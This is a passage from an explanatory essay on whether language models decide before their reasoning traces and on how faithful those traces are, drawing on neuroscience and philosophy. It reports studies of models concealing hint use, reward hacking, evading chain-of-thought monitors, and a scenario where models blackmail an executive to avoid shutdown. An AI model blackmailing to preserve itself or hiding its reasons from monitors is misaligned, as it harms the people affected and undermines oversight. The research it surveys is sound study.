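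Testing the third claim requires changing the hidden state at the right position. In the couplets, Ma and Rui changed it only at the line break and found that this had no effect in two of their three largest models. The steering experiments on reasoning steered the model at every token, so they cannot support a claim about the state before the trace. A better test would add the vector only at the last token of the prompt and let the model write the trace without further steering. If the answer still flipped, the early state would have influenced it, though possibly by changing the reasoning. Researchers could check this by combining the steered prompt state with an unsteered trace.

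The fourth claim is where a tendency differs from a commitment. Because the state before the trace is the same in every run, even a perfect probe can only read the outcome probability. Suppose that half of the prompts lead to "yes" with probability p and the other half with probability 1 − p, where p is more than one half. A random "yes" run comes from the first half with probability p, and a random "no" run comes from the second half with probability p. The probe ranks the pair correctly with probability p², and the two runs tie with probability 2p(1 − p). The AUROC is therefore

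p² + ½ × 2p(1 − p) = p

An AUROC of 0.95 would then mean that the prompt leaves a 5% chance of the other answer. A perfect probe would score 0.66, about what Mendi and Bent found, if every choice were still open at odds of about two to one. Their low score may mean that the choices were still open, or that the prompt had already settled them and the probe missed it. Running the same prompts many times would show which explanation is right.

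A high score shows that the likely answer varies considerably from prompt to prompt. Together with forced answering, it can also show that an answer is available early. But a persuasive argument may still change an answer that is both likely and available. This happened with the misleading arguments about anachronisms and the Python trace, and perhaps with the tool calls for which the early and late probes disagreed.

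The case for an early decision would be strong if, in the same run, the hidden states predicted the answer better than the text did, changing those states alone changed the answer, and the model kept its answer despite reasons to reconsider it. None of these studies of reasoning combines all three tests. Their results support the narrower claim that on easy questions and clear-cut tool calls, the model often has a strong tendency towards its answer before it writes anything, and that this tendency can be read from its hidden states.

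### The same dispute about brain signals

Neuroscientists have argued for decades over a similar inference. In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (1983), Benjamin Libet and colleagues asked people to flex a wrist or finger whenever they felt like it, and to note where a moving spot was on a clock when they first felt the urge. On average, the time people gave for the urge was about a fifth of a second before the movement. But a slow electrical change over the brain, called the readiness potential, began about a third of a second before the reported urge. Many readers concluded that the brain decides before the person is aware of deciding.

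*Unconscious Determinants of Free Decisions in the Human Brain* (Chun Siong Soon and colleagues, 2008) used a method closer to a probe. People in a brain scanner chose freely between a left and a right button. A program trained on brain activity could predict their choice up to about seven seconds before they reported making it, but it was right only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The low accuracy could mean that the program was poor at detecting a choice already made, or that it accurately detected a slight leaning towards one side.

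Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene (2012), in *An Accumulator Model for Spontaneous Neural Activity*, offered another explanation for Libet's result. In their model, a level of activity x changes at each small step of time according to

Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

where I is a weak constant push towards moving, k is the rate at which activity leaks away, ξ is random noise and c is its strength. The person moves when x reaches a threshold, as in the account of the monkeys watching moving dots. Here, though, most of what accumulates is noise, because the task gives people no reason to move at one moment rather than another.

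Researchers find the readiness potential by aligning many recordings at the moment of movement and averaging the activity before it. Every recording ends with activity at the threshold, so the average has to rise beforehand, even if nothing was decided when the rise began. Reasoning traces selected because they ended in "yes" show the same effect. On this account, the early part of the readiness potential reflects fluctuations that made a movement more likely, and the decision comes only when the activity crosses the threshold.

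The comparison with Libet's experiments has limits. Libet studied when people become aware of a decision, while the language model studies compare hidden states with written text and don't measure awareness. His participants also had no reason to move at one moment rather than another, so they picked arbitrarily, whereas a tool call may or may not suit the request.

Researchers can resample a language model's output many times from the same state and count how often each choice follows. Soon and colleagues could not do this with their participants, because they could not return a brain to its state seven seconds before the button press. If a probe predicts a refund and 99 of 100 runs end in one, the prompt had almost completely determined the outcome. If only 61 do, the probe detected a tendency, and the outcome still depended on what the model wrote next.

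## Whether the stated reasons are the reasons for the choice

A reasoning trace can lead a model to an answer without giving the real reasons for it. Researchers call a trace faithful if it matches the reasoning that actually produced the answer, a definition that Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, credit to Jacovi and Goldberg. Nobody can observe that reasoning directly, so experiments test narrower claims:

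- The trace changed the outcome.
- The reason stated in the trace changed the outcome.
- The trace mentions every reason that changed the outcome.

Suppose the customer with the faulty kettle mentions that she runs a popular review blog. The model writes, "The kettle is faulty, and the policy allows some flexibility for defects. I'll confirm the refund in a friendly message," and then answers yes. To find out what affected the answer, the shop runs several versions of the request many times.

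| Version | Refunds |
|---|---|
| Original request, with a trace | 90% |
| Original request, answered without a trace | 40% |
| Kettle works perfectly, with a trace | 88% |
| No mention of the blog, with a trace | 45% |

The trace changed the outcome, since the refund rate was only 40% without one. The stated reason, the defect, made almost no difference. The blog doubled the refund rate but does not appear in the trace. Erasing or corrupting the trace, as in the experiments described earlier, would show that the trace matters but would not reveal either problem.

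*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) defines similar distinctions mathematically. For a prompt P, trace C and answer A, the trace is sufficient if H(A | C) is low, complete if I(P; A | C) is close to zero, and necessary if changing it changes the answer. The paper points out that these properties are logically independent. A trace can be complete in this sense without mentioning every reason for the answer. Once the kettle trace contains "I'll confirm the refund", the prompt barely helps predict the answer, even though the trace never mentions the blog.

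### Planted hints

In the most common test, researchers plant a hint in the prompt so that they know at least one possible influence on the answer. They ask a multiple-choice question with and without the hint, keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, and count how many of the reasoning traces in those cases acknowledge the hint. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the hints in that study, such as a pattern in the positions of the correct answers or a suggestion from an authority, swayed the models without appearing in their explanations.

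Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. Their main result, as Young reports it, was that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints that had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. When reinforcement learning led a model to exploit hints for reward, its traces mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

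Young then tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions, with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 was used as the judge and classified 69.7% of these cases as acknowledging the hint. Rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the hosted model and a broader definition of acknowledgement may explain the difference.

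The measured rate depends greatly on the definition. Young's second classifier searched for phrases such as "the professor said" and passed unclear cases to three other judge models. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace relied on the hint to reach its answer. The two methods gave the following rates for the same cases.

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 (%) | Phrase search and panel (%) |
|---|---|---|
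| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The answer the grading program expects | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| An answer obtained without authorisation | 79.4 | 88.4 |

Nearly every trace in the second row seems to have mentioned the professor, but only about half gave the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. The rest may have mentioned the opinion and then argued for the answer on other grounds.

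Some of the apparent omissions may not be omissions. Young ran each version of a question only once, at temperature 0. Any change to a prompt can change what greedy decoding produces, so a model could switch to the hinted answer for reasons unrelated to the hint. Its trace would then count as unfaithful although it left nothing out.

The newest replication, *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026), corrected for this by measuring how often each model chose the same option without a hint. It tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each on 60 science questions that the model could usually answer. A wrong answer in the question's metadata swayed every model. The models gave that answer without acknowledging the hint more often than they chose it when there was no hint. The difference was 3 percentage points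 for GPT-OSS-120B and 38 for GPT-5.5. However, if Dhoot and colleagues had only summaries of the commercial models' reasoning, some of the hints they count as concealed may have appeared in the raw traces.

Final answers contain even fewer acknowledgements of the hint than traces do. In a keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Anyone who keeps only the model's final message would therefore lose most of what the model had written about its reasons.

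Mismatches also occur without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that, on ordinary test questions, argue for the same answer to contradictory questions, such as "yes" to both "Is A older than B?" and "Is B older than A?" Reasoning models were generally more faithful, but not entirely.

### What an omitted hint does

A hint usually makes an answer more likely without fully determining it. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) measured this in three small reasoning models by running each question up to 500 times with and without a hint. The hint credited an answer to a professor, a friend or the user's dog. For answers that had a probability between 10% and 90% without the hint, it raised the log-odds, log [p / (1 − p)], by about the same amount on average, whatever the starting probability. The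 professor had the largest effect, and the friend and the dog had almost the same effect.

If a hint raises the log-odds of an answer by 1, a probability of 50% rises to 73%. Out of 100 runs with the hint, about 73 would then end in the hinted answer. Provided the hint never turns a run away from that answer, 50 of those 73 would have ended there anyway, and the hint changed the outcome in only 23, or about a third. In the other two thirds, a trace could omit the hint and still accurately explain why the run ended as it did.

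Zaman and Srivastava argue that a trace that omits a hint that influenced the answer may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since any short explanation leaves something out. They sampled many traces that had ended in the hinted answer and estimated the chance that at least one of k traces mentioned the hint. For Gemma 3 4B and a professor's hint, the chance was close to 90% with 16 traces. The chance increased with k, which they take as evidence that the model often reasons about the hint without mentioning it. But it would also increase if mentions were random. If each trace had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance for 16 traces would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%.

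Their other argument is stronger. They separated the effect a hint has through the trace from its direct effect on the answer. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10% with the original prompt and its trace. If adding the hint but keeping the same trace raises the probability to 30%, the direct effect is 20 points. If keeping the original prompt but inserting a trace written under the hint raises it to 45%, the effect through the trace is 35 points. In their experiments with a professor's hint, the hint affected the three small models' answers through the trace even when the trace never mentioned it. Part of this effect may be trivial, because a trace that ends by naming the hinted answer will make that answer more likely.

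In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied how the hint's effect develops along the trace, using 40 traces in which R1-Distill Qwen-14B followed a professor's hint without mentioning it. They removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first few sentences of the trace, and generated 100 continuations. As they kept more sentences, the hinted answer generally became more likely, mostly without a sudden jump. The word "Wait", which often introduces rechecking, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint influences many small steps, so there may be no single false statement in the trace.

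The analysis included only traces that ended in the hinted answer, so the probability of that answer had to rise along the way. The fact that it rose gradually is more informative, but a comparison with traces that reached the same answer without a hint would have been useful.

Their study of job applications is closer to the kettle case. Qwen3-8B read CVs that were identical except for the applicant's name and decided whether to offer an interview. Race and sex almost never came up in its reasoning, but the frequency of some arguments, such as that the applicant was overqualified, varied with the name. In a statistical analysis comparing names typical of Black women and white men, differences in which arguments appeared accounted for 77.5% of the names' effect on the decision, averaged over eight CVs. A stated reason such as "overqualified" can therefore affect the decision while the applicant's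 name affects whether that reason comes up.

### Removing a stated motive

Macar and colleagues also tested stated motives in a scenario from *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025). A model managing a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and will shut the model down that afternoon. Some models threaten to expose him, and their traces often contain sentences about the importance of their own survival. These sentences seem to state the motive for the threat.

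To test this, Macar and colleagues took 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four open-weight models and generated 100 continuations per sentence. Simply deleting a sentence is a poor test because the prompt and earlier text that led to it are still there, so the model may well write something similar a few sentences later. If blackmail then follows as often as before, the thought may have been irrelevant, or it may have had its effect when it reappeared.

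They therefore regenerated the text each time similar content reappeared, and counted how many attempts it took before the thought no longer came up. They call this count resilience. They then compared the outcomes of runs with and without the thought.

Sentences about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, taking about one to four attempts. Removing them changed the outcome by only 0.001 to 0.003 on the same kind of measure as in *Thought Anchors*. With just two outcomes, each about 50% likely, that would be a change of two to four percentage points. Sentences that planned the blackmail, for example by proposing an email to the executive, had larger effects, so the plan mattered more than the stated reason, as in the review blog example.

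Macar and colleagues conclude that the sentences about survival look more like rationalisations than causes, though they add that their method can't rule out self-preservation inside the network. Their conclusion also calls for caution because every version of the prompt still said that the executive would shut the model down. That threat could have influenced each later step, whether or not the model wrote that it wanted to survive. Testing the motive itself would require removing the threat from the prompt.

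The effect of an edit also depends on whether the new sentence is handwritten or comes from the model. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns, the rate of blackmail barely changed on average. When they chose sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had produced at that point, the rate fell much more, in some cases to zero. A handwritten reason that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that the model is insensitive to reasons of that kind.

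### Reasoning on after the answer is fixed

A trace can also mislead about when the model reached its answer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested this at every step of traces from nine open-weight models on seven sets of reasoning problems. They used the logit lens, which computes logits from the hidden states of earlier layers to show which token would score highest if the network stopped there. They counted the model as internally committed if the correct answer had a probability above 30%, then checked whether that answer had already appeared in the trace.

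Suppose a trace has ten steps, the internal measure passes 30% at the third, and the answer first appears in the text at the seventh. The two measures agree on the first two steps and the last four, or 60% of the steps. Average agreement across all the models and tasks was 61.9%. According to Li and colleagues, in 58.0% of the mismatches they detected, the internal measure had stopped changing while the trace went on as if the question were still open. Replacing the text of such steps with text from elsewhere left accuracy almost unchanged.

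But an answer found with the logit lens may be only the model's next word, as Han and colleagues warned, and not its final choice. Li and colleagues also track the correct answer rather than the one the model eventually gives, so a model that settles early on a wrong answer would appear uncommitted throughout. They checked the logit lens against two related techniques and got mostly similar results, but this does not solve either problem.

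The 58% figure also needs care because, as Li and colleagues describe the category, it includes any step where the two measures disagree and the internal one barely changes. That would also include steps where the trace has already given the answer but the internal measure stays low, which is the opposite of continuing to reason after a decision. Only 1.4% of the detections were clear cases of the model committing to an answer at least two steps before its trace stated it. The study is therefore good evidence that a trace doesn't reliably show when a model commits to an answer, but weaker evidence that models usually pretend to be undecided.

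### When the reasoning has to be written down

*When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) defends the value of traces. As Dhoot and colleagues summarise the argument, a model can omit its real reasons when it could answer without a trace. If the task takes more computation than a single pass allows, the model has to write down the necessary steps, where a reader can see them. This fits the mathematical results on the cup shuffles.

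Emmons and colleagues tested this on Google's Gemini models with hints that required a calculation, and Dhoot and colleagues used similar hints on their 11 models. For example, a hint might define the answer as (X + D) mod 4, where each letter stands for its place in the alphabet, counting from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, the remainder is 2, and the hint points to option C.

For most of the models, unacknowledged use of the complex hints fell to about the rate at which they chose the same option without any hint. GPT-5.5's use fell from 38 percentage points above that rate with simple hints to 5 points above it with complex ones. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of the complex hints, but its reasoning almost always showed the calculation.

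The result supports the argument, with some reservations. Dhoot and colleagues counted a simple hint as acknowledged if the trace referred to or relied on the supplied answer. They counted a complex hint as acknowledged if the trace contained the worked calculation, even if nothing in the trace identified it as the reason for the answer. A model may also follow fewer complex hints because it can't work them out, or because working them out gives it time to reject them. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

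Models also differ in what they must write down. Most of the 11 models needed a trace to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 could do it almost as well without one. The need to write steps down therefore gives less protection as models learn to do more in a single pass, and it gives the least for choices like the kettle refund, which probably take few dependent steps. Models often wrote out calculations when they didn't need to, but Dhoot and colleagues suggest that this may be a habit from training, and different training could remove it.

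### How people explain their choices

People misreport their reasons too. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected examples in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. Forty percent picked the pair on the far right, and 12% picked the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and almost all denied that it could have affected them.

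In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, participants chose which of two photographed faces they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them a photograph and asked them to explain their choice, but sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they usually explained a choice they had never made, sometimes citing features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. This effect is called choice blindness.

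The experimenter saw these people point to a face, so we know they made a choice even though their explanation of it was wrong. In the same way, a model's false account of its reasons does not show that it made no decision. Without assuming that the trace is accurate, researchers can still find out whether there were live options, when the outcome became settled and whether it resists disturbance.

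The stockings are a harder case because the shoppers had no good reason to prefer one pair. By Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser's distinction, they were picking, although they described themselves as choosing. A model may do the same. If it grants refunds at the same rate whether or not the kettle works, it did not grant them because of the defect, however sensible the trace sounds. The false report hides this failure, but the unchanged refund rate is the evidence that the model did not choose for that reason.

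The comparison with people is imperfect because the shoppers and the people with photographs gave their explanations afterwards, too late to affect the choice. A reasoning trace comes before the answer and can affect it. Even if the blog led the model to write "The kettle is faulty", that sentence may then make a refund more likely, so a rationalisation can become one of the causes of the choice. Choice blindness is more like an explanation that the shop requests after the refund, or a trace that gives reasons for a tool call that researchers induced by steering.

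An unreliable report can still provide some evidence. Suppose the shop thinks there is a 30% chance that the blog made the difference, and that the model never cites the blog when it made no difference. If the model mentions such influences 70% of the time, a trace that leaves the blog out lowers the chance to 0.09 / 0.79, or about 11%. If the model mentions them only 25% of the time, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with the hints it was given, the chance falls only to 24%. The shop can't use tests with professors and answer keys to work out which rate applies to review blogs. To find out how the model decided, the shop would have to change the request and see whether the answer changes.

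## What does the deciding, and when the word is useful

The shop can find out what an answer depends on by changing the request, but that doesn't show what made the decision. People use "the model" to mean several different things, and "the model decided to refuse" may be true of one and false of another.

### What "the model" can refer to

The smallest thing that might do the deciding is a single pass of the network, which turns the text so far into probabilities for the next token. If the shop asks for a bare yes or no, one pass does all the weighing, so that is where to look for a decision. A run with a 400-token trace contains more than 400 passes, and most deal with only a small part of the question. One may compare 35 days with 30, while another adds a comma. The sampler draws the token only after the pass finishes, so the pass never includes the outcome.

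The weights are the numbers inside the network that training fixed. They help explain why this model grants 61% of such refunds when another might grant 30%. But they are the same whether a run ends in yes or no, and they don't change during the run. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) calls the weights and the network's design together the "bare-bones" model and compares it to an encyclopedia. Someone might say that Wikipedia knew which country is south of Rwanda, but they would only mean that it contained the information. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) adds that belief is closely connected to behaviour, and that the bare-bones model does nothing until it is part of a larger system. This applies at least as strongly to deciding, which happens at a particular time.

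A run consists of the prompt, all the passes, all the draws and the text they produce. The sampler, which the sampling argument treats as external, is outside the network but inside the run. If the run is what decides, the draws are part of its deciding, even when they aren't sensible. If the trace supports a refund but the last draw produces "no", the run has still refused, contrary to its own reasoning.

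The character that the model plays is another candidate for what decides. Shanahan and colleagues distinguish the simulator, which is the network with its sampler and user interface, from the characters it can produce. They say a character can appear to have beliefs and goals, but the simulator has neither. Suppose 61% of requests succeed when the shop's prompt introduces the model as Max, a generous assistant, but only 35% succeed when the prompt makes Max a strict auditor. The network is the same in both cases, so the role explains the difference, although Max can act only through a run of the model.

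It is also unclear what a character would mean by "I". Shanahan and colleagues point out that a character trying to protect itself might protect the hardware, the process serving all current users, the single conversation, or a saved state that someone could restart later. Their account covers networks before any reinforcement learning, and they warn that such training may break down the distinction between simulator and character. Reasoning models have had a lot of reinforcement learning, so the account may fit them less well.

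The largest candidate is the deployed system, which includes the software around the model, the tools it can use, the shop's instructions, and the people who wrote them and gave the model authority to pay. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that if an AI system makes free choices, the whole system makes them rather than the device it runs on, just as a person makes choices rather than their brain. By the whole system he means the agent that the hardware and software implement together, which is closer to the run than to the deployed system.

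### When several runs vote

It matters which candidate one picks when the shop runs the model several times and takes the most common answer. Researchers call this majority voting or self-consistency, and *Position* describes it as the simplest way to select one output from many. If there are two possible answers and each of n runs is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

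P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k runs are right. For five runs that are each right 60% of the time, this gives 0.346 for exactly three right, 0.259 for four and 0.078 for all five, or 68% in total.

| Number of runs | Majority right if each run is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each run is right 40% of the time | Chance that one given run decides the vote |
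|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% | 35% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% | 10% |

The last column is the chance that the other runs are tied, the only case in which changing one run's answer would change the result. The improvement in the second column depends on how the 60% accuracy is spread across questions. Voting helps on every question if the model gets each one right in 60% of its runs, but it changes nothing if the model always gets the same 60% of questions right and the rest wrong.

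In the kettle case, the chance of a refund rises from 61% to 70% with five votes and 87% with 25. The shop can therefore raise the customer's chances by 26 percentage points if it pays for more runs, without changing the request, the policy or the network.

The best candidate for what makes the decision is the whole system, meaning the five runs and the rule for counting their votes. Its outcome is open beforehand, is settled once three votes agree, and changes if the facts of the request change enough. No single run makes the final choice. A run that ends in "no" when the other four end in "yes" is like an outvoted judge, who decided how to vote but did not decide the case. The program that counts the votes produces the result, but it does so without processing any information about the kettle.

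It is less clear whether such a system has reasons. Suppose the policy grants a refund only if the kettle is faulty and the customer did not cause the fault. One run accepts both conditions and votes to pay. A second finds the kettle faulty but blames the customer, and a third clears the customer but finds no fault, so both vote to refuse. The system refuses by two votes to one, although two of the three runs accept each condition. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Each refusing run has a reason, but the other two runs reject it, so the system has no single line of reasoning that leads to its answer.

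### Whether the trace is part of the thinker

Even for a single run, one could object that the network does the thinking and the trace is only a tool, like a clerk's notepad. Philosophers have had the same argument about people. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there and sets off. Inga, whose memory is good, remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They point out that he always has the notebook with him, can easily find what he needs in it, trusts it automatically, and accepted each entry when he wrote it.

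A trace meets these conditions to varying degrees. It is always available within a run, but it is available between turns only if the software keeps it. Trust varies with the situation. In Kudo and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, the answers always followed a forced trace, while the model that Zhou and colleagues tested usually recovered from a planted error if it could continue. Otto, too, might question an entry that looked wrong. Acceptance is harder to establish for a trace because, while Otto chooses the words he writes, the sampler can add a word to which the network assigned a 2% probability.

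Critics of Clark and Chalmers, notably Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, reply that something can affect a thinker without being part of it. This reply is somewhat convincing for Otto, who could still think if he lost his notebook, but less so for a reasoning model. If someone deleted the model's text between one step and the next, nothing of the run would remain, because even the stored intermediate results are computed from that text. There is therefore a stronger case for counting the trace as part of whatever decides than for counting the notebook.

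But being part of the process does not make the trace a readable record of it. Otto's notebook works because he reads the address as an address. *Position* suggests that a trace may work more like an addition to the prompt:

P(solved | T + A) > P(solved | T)

Here T is the task and A is the added text. The inequality can hold even if A makes no sense to a person. The paper compares A to strings of apparent gibberish that can make a model ignore its safety training. It also cites another result from the maze experiments, in which networks trained on a mix of matching and swapped traces did worse than networks trained on only one kind. This suggests that it mattered more for the traces to be consistent than to be meaningful.

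This does not seem to be true of all traces, so reading one can still reveal something about a choice. In the study of job applications by Macar and colleagues, differences in which arguments appeared in the traces accounted for most of the effect of the applicant's name. *Position* offers its account as speculation, and the maze networks were small and trained from scratch on artificial traces. When models reason in ordinary language about ordinary choices, the content of the trace often affects the choice, though not always in the way the text suggests.

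### When the word predicts something

Daniel Dennett proposed a practical test for mental vocabulary. Someone takes the intentional stance when they predict a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. Dennett calls anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" an intentional system (quoted in List).

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett illustrates this with a woman who answers the phone and learns that her husband is bringing his boss home for dinner. She asks him to buy some wine on the way. Anyone who overhears her can predict that two people will soon arrive by car with a bottle of wine. A physicist who knew the position of every particle could predict this too, but only after an enormous calculation, and would not see why a different route or car would have led to the same result.

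Suppose a reasoning model has a tool for issuing refunds and writes, "The policy covers this defect, so I'll issue the refund." The claim that it has decided to call the tool leads to several predictions:

- It will call the tool with the right order number.
- If the tool returns a temporary error, it will try again.
- It would have done the same if the shop had worded its instructions slightly differently.
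- It will stop if it learns that the customer already has the money.

If all this is true, the network's probabilities imply it too, but someone who relied on them would have to run the model in each situation to find out. The word "decided" lets a person make all the predictions at once, and those predictions can turn out to be wrong.

The evidence so far covers only some of these predictions. The forced answers that Datta and colleagues collected suggest that a model's choice of tool is usually stable within a run, at least where the right tool is obvious. The refusal experiments count against the third prediction, because two openings with almost the same meaning led one small model to opposite outcomes. To justify the word "decision" for a particular model and task, researchers would need to introduce errors and reword the instructions, then check whether the model still carried out its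 plan.

Where resampling shows a nearly even split, the distribution predicts better. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the forecast and the result, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. If the true chance of yes is p, someone who simply predicts yes has an average error of 1 − p. Someone who predicts the probability p has an average error of

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

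so ignoring the distribution adds an error of (1 − p) − p(1 − p) = (1 − p)². At the start of the kettle run, when p is 0.61, the extra error is 0.15. After a trace that argues for the refund, p is 0.95 and the extra error is only 0.0025. Someone who said at the start that the model had decided to pay would be wrong in 39 runs out of 100, while the same claim at the end of such a trace would lose almost nothing.

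To be useful, the word "decided" has to improve predictions about what would happen in other circumstances. Low error on one forecast is not enough. A coin weighted to land heads 99% of the time is easy to predict, but saying that it decided on heads adds nothing, because the coin does not try again after an error or stop when it learns something new.

Shanahan and colleagues give an example of a mental description that does this. A chatbot plays a dishonest car dealer with two buyers, one who knows the car's mileage but not its age, and one who knows its age but not its mileage. If the chatbot plays the part well, it will lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage. We can predict both lies from the description "it is trying to deceive them", but we would miss the pattern if we only counted how often it misstates the age. Shanahan and colleagues also suggest regenerating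 a false answer many times to help identify its source. If the answers vary widely, the chatbot is making things up, and if they hardly vary, the network has probably learned something false or is playing a deceptive character.

List proposes a similar causal test. An agent's state controls an action if the agent would not have taken the action without that state, and would still have taken it with that state in similar circumstances. In the kettle case, the relevant state might be a trace that concludes in favour of the refund. The refund follows 95% of the time with this state and only 10% of the time without it, so the state approximately passes the test. The exact value of one number in one layer would usually fail the first condition, because the refund would still follow in many runs where that number was different. List's test does not show why the trace favoured the refund. The state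 would still control the payment if the trace favoured the refund because of the customer's popular review blog.

*Position* uses "commitment" in another sense for tool calls. A tool call is a commitment to the outside world because the model may be unable to undo it. Whether it can be undone depends on the tool, not on how the model came to make the call. If a model has a 3% chance of deleting a file and the sampler draws that option, the file is gone, even though nothing earlier in the run had determined that it would be deleted.

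### The dispute over mental words

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan accepts everyday uses of the intentional stance. People say that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed, which is harmless because nobody thinks the watch can understand anything. Such language is riskier with language models, because their behaviour makes it easy to forget that the words are shorthand. Shanahan argues that when a model continues "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star", the bare model is predicting which words are likely to come next, and that it does the same when asked who first walked on the moon. He reserves belief in the full sense for systems that can check their statements against the world and revise them.

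Shanahan finds reasoning harder to judge, because the validity of a logical inference doesn't depend on its subject matter. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, and a system needs no contact with the world to work this out. He is concerned about trust, because a theorem prover is reliable when its steps follow the structure of the logic, while a language model may produce a valid argument by imitating other arguments.

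In the 2024 note, Shanahan describes a series of systems that mental words fit increasingly well, from the bare model to chatbots, systems that see images and use tools, and finally robots. He rejects some readers' interpretation of the paper as meaning that language models are merely predictors and can't have beliefs. He suggests that "belief" applies most naturally when someone goes to look whether a pot is full and then acts on what they find. By this standard, a model that looks up the customer's order and changes its answer as a result is a better candidate for "decided" than one that only continues a text.

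*Position*, by Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University, objects more specifically to treating traces as thoughts. It argues that traces can help models without having to make sense, though they sometimes do, and that users who assume they must make sense will trust answers for bad reasons. In one of the group's studies, people who saw a trace or its summary were more likely to accept the answer, whether or not it was correct. A long trace also need not mean a hard problem. A network trained on complicated mazes often wrote extremely long traces for open grids where the path was trivial. The paper recommends checking the answer itself. This is good advice for mathematics, but a decision about a borderline refund has no established correct answer to check against.

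Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* shows how strongly the two sides disagree. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that a model that solved a well-known open problem in mathematics in 2026 reasons as a human would, and that anyone can read its released chain of thought. The article points out that OpenAI had instead released a summary, which two human experts rewrote with the help of another model. Kambhampati thinks the trace works more like muttering to jog one's memory, and that its exact words hardly matter.

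The article also cites a 1976 warning by the computer scientist Drew McDermott that a programmer who names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program is supposed to show. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone becomes convinced that it understands something. The five tests for a decision are consistent with this advice because researchers can apply all of them without first calling anything a decision.

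*Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever, 2025) defends ordinary mental vocabulary and criticises arguments that a language model is "just" autocomplete. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed cotton and linen, but it doesn't follow that it is just that and has no value. A sceptic could add that text prediction explains everything a model does. Cappelen and Dever reply that if "everything" includes understanding and answering questions, the sceptic has conceded the point, and if it leaves them out, the sceptic has assumed the conclusion. The reply works against this kind of scepticism, but showing that a system could be more than autocomplete does not show that it decided to refuse a refund.

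They also warn against concluding from a model's mistakes that it has no mind. Children give irrelevant answers and make things up, and nobody doubts that they think. This is a fair point about minds in general, but it does less to defend the claim that a model decided something in a particular run. That claim implies some stability, so an outcome that changes whenever the wording does is direct evidence against it.

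Cappelen and Dever argue directly from chatbots' visible behaviour, such as answering questions and making suggestions. Goldstein and Levinstein instead test models against existing philosophical theories and reach a more guarded conclusion. One of their main examples of internal representation is a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, yet probes could read the state of each square from its hidden states with an error rate of 1.7%. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive but inconclusive evidence that models have plans of action. They also mention that existing concepts may have no definite application to language models, in which case philosophers might do better to design new ones.

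These positions conflict less than their titles suggest. Shanahan is mostly concerned with belief, Kambhampati and colleagues with the meaning of traces, and Cappelen and Dever with a bad inference. A model could decide to call a tool, in the sense that the predictions above hold, even if the explanation in its trace were false. Kambhampati and colleagues allow for something like this when they exclude tool calls from their criticism because the receiving tool has to be able to interpret the call.

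### A score that counts as a decision

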